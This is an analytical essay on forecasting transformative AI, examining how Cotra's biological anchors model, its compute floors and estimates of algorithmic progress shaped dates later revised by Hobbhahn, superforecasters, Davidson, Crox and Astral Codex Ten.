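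Scher considered this a minor issue because a single task usually costs so little. An attacker would hardly care whether a working exploit cost $2 or $24. Shah thought the cost did matter for the hardest tasks currently worth paying for. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at a high setting on the ARC-AGI reasoning test. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on the top-scoring model of the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the price of any fixed score fell. Among the best-value models, holding cost constant roughly halved the rate of improvement on GPQA.

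These costs matter under Cotra's definition of a transformative model, because the model has to transform the economy by running in many copies. A model that could do any job for $3,000 a task might meet a capability threshold years before it was cheap enough to run at that scale. But a forecast based only on training compute could also predict too late a date, if developers reach the threshold by letting a smaller model think for longer.

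Evaluators can also misjudge the pace of progress. Most tests limit how much computation a model may use. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, raising this limit changes both the measured capability of AI agents and how fast frontier AI seems to advance.

### Amodei's guess and Epoch AI's

Amodei, who had access to a leading company's records, guessed that the dollar cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of four each year. The essay compares this with an earlier figure of 1.68 times a year, based on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, and notes that the earlier figure left out hardware and how efficiently developers use it. If the fourfold figure includes hardware that gets 30% cheaper each year, better methods contribute a gain of only about 2.8 times a year.

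Amodei also explained that companies rarely use these gains to save money, because a more capable model is worth so much that they spend the whole saving on a better one. The leading company's training runs therefore seldom show how cheaply it could now match last year's model, so that evidence has to come from smaller models and from rivals. The essay's main example compares prices rather than training costs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, outscored it on most benchmarks at about a tenth of the price, which is equivalent to a price drop of about sixfold a year.

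Ho's higher guess for Epoch AI, about 10 times a year, draws on both catch-up and frontier studies, so it is not a clean estimate of either. Ho also noted that the number looks strange over a longer period. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, and at 10 times a year its methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two designs are not very different. Better data and gains that grow with scale might explain the rest, but Ho was not sure they are large enough. One comparison at a fixed amount of training compute implies a lower rate, 2 to 5 times a year. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a broad knowledge test.

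Later studies on Epoch AI's page take up other questions, such as whether AI is speeding up programming at OpenAI. Better figures for frontier progress would probably have to come from the developers, who have reasons to keep them secret. The evaluation group METR saw internal company evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative because it might help competitors. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) said that gains in compute efficiency appeared to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research, but did not give a rate.

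Of the published estimates, the Rosetta Stone's sixfold gain per year is the closest to the kind needed to forecast the first AGI. Its range is too wide to rule out either Cotra's assumption or a rate far above Amodei's.

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | What gets cheaper | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | Text-prediction score | Pretraining | 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Capability of the leading models | Training at the frontier | 6 (1 to 50) |
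| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct method | Capability already reached | Training to catch up | 10 (2 to 400) |
| MIRI, median | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | Training to catch up | 16 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | Training to catch up | 57 |
| MIRI, Scher's overall view | Capability already reached | Training to catch up | 20 (2 to 200) |
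| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Benchmark score | Running a model, in dollars | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | Benchmark score, hardware prices and competition | Running a model, in operations | 3 |
| Amodei | Model performance | Training, in dollars | 4 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | Training compute | Training at GPT-3's scale | 2 to 5 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Capability | All stages of training | 10 (2 to 50) |

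## 2022 to 2026: The forecast recalculated with measured rates

In August 2022, two years after circulating the draft, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI (TAI) from 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. None of her main changes simply shortened the halving times, although even the measurement she had relied on showed faster algorithmic progress than she had assumed.

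Cotra's most important change was to lower the bar for transformative AI (TAI). In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. She now thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because AI that greatly speeds up AI development would soon lead to AI that can do the rest. Researchers could also train such a model with quicker feedback. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself. Cotra therefore gave more weight to short horizons and added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

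She also found that her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was almost ten times too low, because newer chips were better, large buyers paid less than the list price, and developers were using more of each chip's theoretical speed. A tenfold correction is 3.3 doublings, which moves the medium-horizon date from about 2045 to about 2041. Finally, she wanted research progress to depend on investment in research, which would probably make progress faster than the trendlines she had drawn without much thought.

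### One value or a range

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, changed the rate in Cotra's model, assuming that the compute required halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years. His best-guess version of the model gave a median of 2036.

Much of that shift came from a different assumption about how many operations per second a transformative model would perform. Cotra had assumed ten times as many as the brain, while Hobbhahn assumed about a third as many. He argued that people learn from very little data, so the brain may have to be larger than a machine that can learn from far more. The two assumptions differ by 1.5 orders of magnitude, but in Cotra's formula a network that performs more operations per second also has more parameters and needs more data, so the difference in training compute is about 2.7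 orders of magnitude. Hobbhahn's assumption therefore reduces the medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 6 × 10^31. If the floor falls in proportion, the date moves from 2045 to 2037 without any change in the halving time.

Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the halving time instead of distributions that change over time. Under the medium-horizon anchor, with Cotra's hardware and spending trends, a project could afford the training run in about 2050 if requirements halve every 3.5 years, in 2045 if they halve every two years, and in 2036 if they halve every eight months without reaching a floor. If all three rates are plausible, the forecast spans fourteen years, even without counting uncertainty about the brain.

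In December 2023 Hobbhahn added that even his aggressive version, with a median of about 2032, now seemed too conservative. His own median had moved to 2030 or earlier.

### Faster progress and a later date

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, and about thirty of these answered questions that resembled inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports the model's output when the institute used their median answers as inputs.

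| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2 years at first | 8.4 years |
| Compute required halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median for TAI | about 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their inputs gave a date forty years later than hers. Hadshar attributes most of the difference to their forecasts of chip prices and especially of spending. By July 2023, the most expensive training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. Their forecast of the halving time covered only image classification, but when the institute lengthened it to allow for AGI being a harder target, the output hardly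 changed.

Cotra's floors on compute requirements help explain why the halving time mattered so little. On the superforecasters' figures, the largest project could afford about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and this amount would grow by only 0.36 doublings a year. The medium-horizon requirement would fall to its floor of 3 × 10^31 FLOP by about 2040, but the largest project could not afford that much until about 2080. Better methods would not lower the requirement any further during those forty years. Without the floor, the same inputs give a date of about 2055.

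### What the floor does to the date

Summarising the reply of Yudkowsky's fictional OpenPhil on Astral Codex Ten in 2022, Scott Alexander wrote that the model isn't very sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. His experiment with the spreadsheet could not test this, because he changed several other inputs along with the halving time. Changing only the halving time gives a clearer answer.

The medium-horizon requirement starts at 3 × 10^34 FLOP and reaches its floor after ten halvings. That takes 20 years at Cotra's rate but less than seven if the requirement halves every eight months, so it would reach its floor before the end of 2031. But available compute starts at 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and doesn't reach the floor until about 2044. Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress therefore moves the date when compute meets the requirement from about 2045 to about 2044, a gain of less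 than a year, and an immediate drop to the floor would also give 2044.

If there is no floor, the eight-month rate makes the run affordable in about 2036. By then the requirement has fallen to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, about one-eightieth of the level at which Cotra expected it to stop falling.

The same calculation for all six anchors uses her median requirements and her hardware and spending trends:

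| Anchor | Cotra's rate and floor | Halving every 8 months, Cotra's floor | Halving every 8 months, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2036 | 2031 |
| Genome | 2044 | 2039 | 2035 |
| Medium horizon | 2045 | 2044 | 2036 |
| Long horizon | 2063 | 2063 | 2041 |
| Evolution | 2078 | 2078 | 2046 |

Faster algorithmic progress changes a forecast date only if the compute requirement would otherwise still be above its floor when a project can afford the run. At Cotra's three-year halving time, the genome anchor's requirement is still falling in 2044, so a faster rate changes its date. The long-horizon and evolution anchors reach their floors before anyone can afford the runs, so only a lower floor can change their dates. Lowering the floor moves them by 22 and 32 years, respectively.

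These figures assume that requirements fall at a constant rate and then stop abruptly, whereas Cotra's curves flatten gradually. If the medium-horizon requirement instead starts falling at the same speed but closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to its floor each year, the faster rate moves the date from about 2050 to about 2045. That shift is larger than the one in the table, but still much smaller than the effect of removing the floor.

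The 2022 claim was therefore roughly right about Cotra's model with its floors, because doubling or tripling the speed of algorithmic progress in the spreadsheet changed the forecast little. But the floors were also assumptions about algorithmic progress, and Cotra's report gave less evidence for them than for the rates. Users who saw how little the forecast changed might have underestimated the importance of algorithmic progress.

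Her ceiling on spending has a similar effect. If budgets grow faster than she expected, they reach 1% of American output sooner, but the amount available after 2042 is the same as in her original forecast, so a medium-horizon date in the mid-2040s hardly changes.

### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI systems that help with research before AGI arrives. He summarised the work in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. According to the abstract of his Open Philanthropy report, his best guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value.

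Between those two points, AI does a growing share of research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up the growth of effective compute. Davidson used a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress depends on how much labour and compute go into research, and each further improvement takes more of both. Astral Codex Ten reports that his additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's data. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year. According to Alexander, when Crox entered Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast date for AGI was 2030.

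That description leaves out half of what Crox did. He also reduced the amount of effective compute that AGI requires, from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, measured with the algorithms of 2022. The separate effects on the model's central scenario were:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
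| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for slower growth as training runs become more expensive, and considered scenarios from 2026 to 2035. His figure of 2030 is the mean of that forecast. On their own, the measured growth rates would have left the date in the mid-2030s. Those rates include faster growth in physical compute as well as better methods.

The lower requirement rests on Crox's guess that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, automating all of the tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them. Crox calculated the requirement for AGI from these numbers. If the models could automate only 1% of the tasks and the gap is eight orders of magnitude, the requirement is 10^35 FLOP, 500 times higher.

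This way of choosing the starting figure avoids the comparison with brains that Yudkowsky rejected, and researchers can improve its inputs as they observe what AI can do. But forecasters still have to assume a relation between compute and the share of tasks that AI can automate, up to a level nobody has observed.

### Was algorithmic progress the main error?

Astral Codex Ten concluded in its 2026 retrospective that Cotra's forecast was too late mainly because she underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. She and Davidson were fairly close on spending and chip prices, though they ignored the tendency of training runs to get longer. They expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or threefold. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between these two rates accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

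Cotra expected compute to grow by a factor of only about 1.9 a year after 2025, or about 2.5 with better methods included. The growth rates that Crox used therefore differ from her projections for those years even more than the 3.6 figure suggests.

Alexander explains the error by saying that Hernandez and Brown's target, matching AlexNet, was an easy one, and that later work found faster progress on harder targets. The arithmetic supports only part of this explanation:

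| Rate | Improvement per year | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, as rounded by Crox | 1.3 times | 0.38 |
| AlexNet study | 1.7 times | 0.75 |
| Epoch AI's later figure | 3 times | 1.58 |

About two thirds of the gap is the difference between the rate measured in the AlexNet study and the later figure. The other third arises because Cotra assumed a slower rate than the study measured, to allow for the difficulty of a transformative task.

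The easy target probably doesn't explain the larger part of the difference either, since Erdil and Besiroglu found much faster progress even at AlexNet's accuracy. Better data and the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales may explain more of it. Experiments at small, roughly fixed scales give rates close to the AlexNet result, so Cotra's source may have measured one kind of progress correctly but missed the kind that came with growing training runs.

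With Cotra's floors in place, correcting this one input would have left the medium-horizon date in the mid-2040s, contrary to Astral Codex Ten's claim that it would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. The medium-horizon anchor is a fair test because, as Alexander notes, the high and low anchors roughly cancel out and using it alone barely changes the result. The claim becomes plausible if the floors are also removed, which moves the date to 2036. The date moves to about 2033 if requirements also start to fall in 2020, the year to which Cotra's figures apply, instead of 2025. Cotra underestimated both how fast requirements would fall and how far.

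Cotra's horizon concerns how soon a model gets feedback in training, while METR measures the length of the tasks a model can do. Alexander confuses the two when he thinks events have ruled out her short horizon because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. If a model that learned mainly by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, that is evidence for her short-horizon anchor.

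### Did the framework fail, or only its inputs?

Astral Codex Ten finds the episode encouraging for forecasting because progress did come mostly from more compute, researchers could measure better methods as a multiple of compute, and changing two inputs moved the forecast date from the 2050s to around 2030. Alexander still considers the forecast a failure in practice, since one bad input was enough to ruin an otherwise careful model.

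The blogger Nostalgebraist had earlier dismissed the model as a wrapper around Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. Nostalgebraist argued that if the trend lasts long enough, somebody will eventually be able to afford any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution, and added almost in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress also deserved little trust. Alexander rejected the main argument because it is useful to calculate when the compute becomes affordable, as the model does. He accepted the wider point that a model with many parts can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers.

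A commenter on the retrospective suspected that social pressure had largely determined the forecast in advance. If Cotra had entered a faster rate, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. As evidence, the commenter cited her 2022 revision, in which changes to other parts of the model moved the median by ten years, in the same direction as the opinions of people around her. Cotra had worried about such pressures and thought they could push her either way.

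Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress to work with, and that even its unadjusted rate would have given a date far too late. The recalculation supports his second point, since a 16-month halving time puts the medium-horizon date at about 2044 with the floor and 2041 without it. But it does not resolve the suspicion about the other inputs, which could reasonably have been set quite differently. Hobbhahn's version, for example, reached 2036 partly by using a different guess about the brain.

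Another forecaster recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, correcting each input and getting a median of about 2030. This suggests that the framework worked for someone with better judgement, but also that it did little to constrain the answer, since two informed people could use it and differ by twenty years. The spreadsheet could show where they disagreed, but there was not enough evidence in 2020 to settle the disagreement.

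Judging the inputs by the date they produce is also a problem, because AGI has not arrived in the sense these models use. Alexander is therefore comparing Cotra's median with what informed people now expect. Observed growth rates do show that Cotra's estimates of them were wrong. The agreement between Crox's date of 2030 and current opinion is weaker evidence, because forecasters could be wrong too, and some of them rely on similar models.

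Newer models still use the growth of effective compute but replace the biological estimates of how much is needed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places itself in a line of work running from Moravec through Cotra and Davidson. Its first milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project, the original version used METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that models can complete to estimate the effective compute required for this milestone.

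### What kept the rate high

A forecast based on measured rates assumes those rates will last. While methods were improving threefold a year, companies were also rapidly expanding their research staff and the compute available for experiments. If those inputs drive progress, the rate of improvement could fall when their growth slows.

Davidson's model gives a rough idea of how much. It assumes that each doubling of research inputs eventually produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To reproduce a threefold yearly gain, Crox had to assume that the inputs grow 2.4 times a year:

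| Yearly growth in research inputs | Long-run yearly gain in efficiency | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | 3 times | 8 months |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 3 years |

On these assumptions, Cotra's slow rates could still be right for the 2030s, because a laboratory cannot multiply its researchers and experimental compute by 2.4 every year for long. Crox's central scenario assumed that growth would slow from 3x a year to about 2.25x by the early 2030s, when training budgets would be approaching hundreds of billions of dollars.

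Slower growth would matter less if the requirement were already low by then. If requirements halve every eight months until 2028 and every two years afterwards, the medium-horizon date moves from 2036 to about 2042, assuming Cotra's hardware and spending trends and no floor on requirements. If AI instead speeds up research and requirements halve every four months from 2028, the date is about 2033.

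### AI research done by AI

Automated researchers could replace the missing growth in human labour. If AI did all the research on algorithms while the number of chips stayed the same, a doubling in efficiency would let those chips run twice as many AI researchers. In Davidson's model, doubling the research input produces another 1.25 doublings in efficiency, which then produce about 1.6 more, so progress accelerates without any new hardware.

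The result changes if research also depends on compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute contribute equally and only labour grows, doubling labour produces 0.625 doublings of efficiency. The next round produces 0.39, and the process ends after a total of about 2.7 doublings. With returns of 1.25, labour has to contribute more than 80% for progress to keep accelerating.

Better methods might ease this limit by reducing the compute that experiments need. A team repeating last year's experiment may need only a third as much. But this helps less when an idea's value is clear only at large scale, as was largely true of the Transformer. To find the next such idea, a million automated researchers might still have to wait for a few very large training runs.

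Coordination may be another limit. In a July 2026 report, Epoch AI argues that even millions of virtual researchers may make limited progress, because somebody has to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Models of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, usually omit this. The evidence on all these limits is poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Epoch AI warned that the existing arguments rest on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and called for experiments to replace them.

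Signs of faster programming are easier to find. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Methods may not improve four times as fast as a result, because researchers may spend much of the time they save waiting for experiments.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

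A month later, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts are compatible if improvements are getting harder to find. In Davidson's model, research inputs have to keep growing to hold the rate of improvement steady, so AI could make a major contribution while the index kept rising along the same line. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing more recent work. The October report is stronger evidence for a forecast because it compares progress with an earlier trend, although a capability index does not measure how much of the trend came from better methods. The report does not support assuming that the halving time at Google DeepMind had already shortened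 by then.

### How 2030 compares with other forecasts

At the beginning of 2026, Astral Codex Ten said that serious forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates mostly from people who expect deep learning to fail. Crox's date of 2030 is near the early end of that range. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident in them after revising its model.

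The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates that June, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, it had asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, in both cases assuming this happens this century.

The panel's target explains part of the difference. If AI remained behind the best people in a single occupation, the target would not be met, even if AI had already transformed the rest of the economy. A compute-based model also estimates when training becomes affordable. Hobbhahn allowed up to four more years for developers to build the system and for it to have a transformative effect, but this covers only a small part of the gap between 2030 and the panel's dates. Someone who accepts both forecasts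 has to believe that AI will meet the panel's standard well over a decade after the training becomes affordable.

Superforecasters have been too cautious about the inputs before, as in their 2022 forecast of training budgets. Hadshar reports that in a survey at the end of the same tournament, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and TAI less than 4%. Even with the superforecasters' pessimistic inputs, Cotra's model gave TAI about a 35% chance by that year. The 2026 question used a different definition and assumed success this century, so comparing the answers does not show how far their views have moved.
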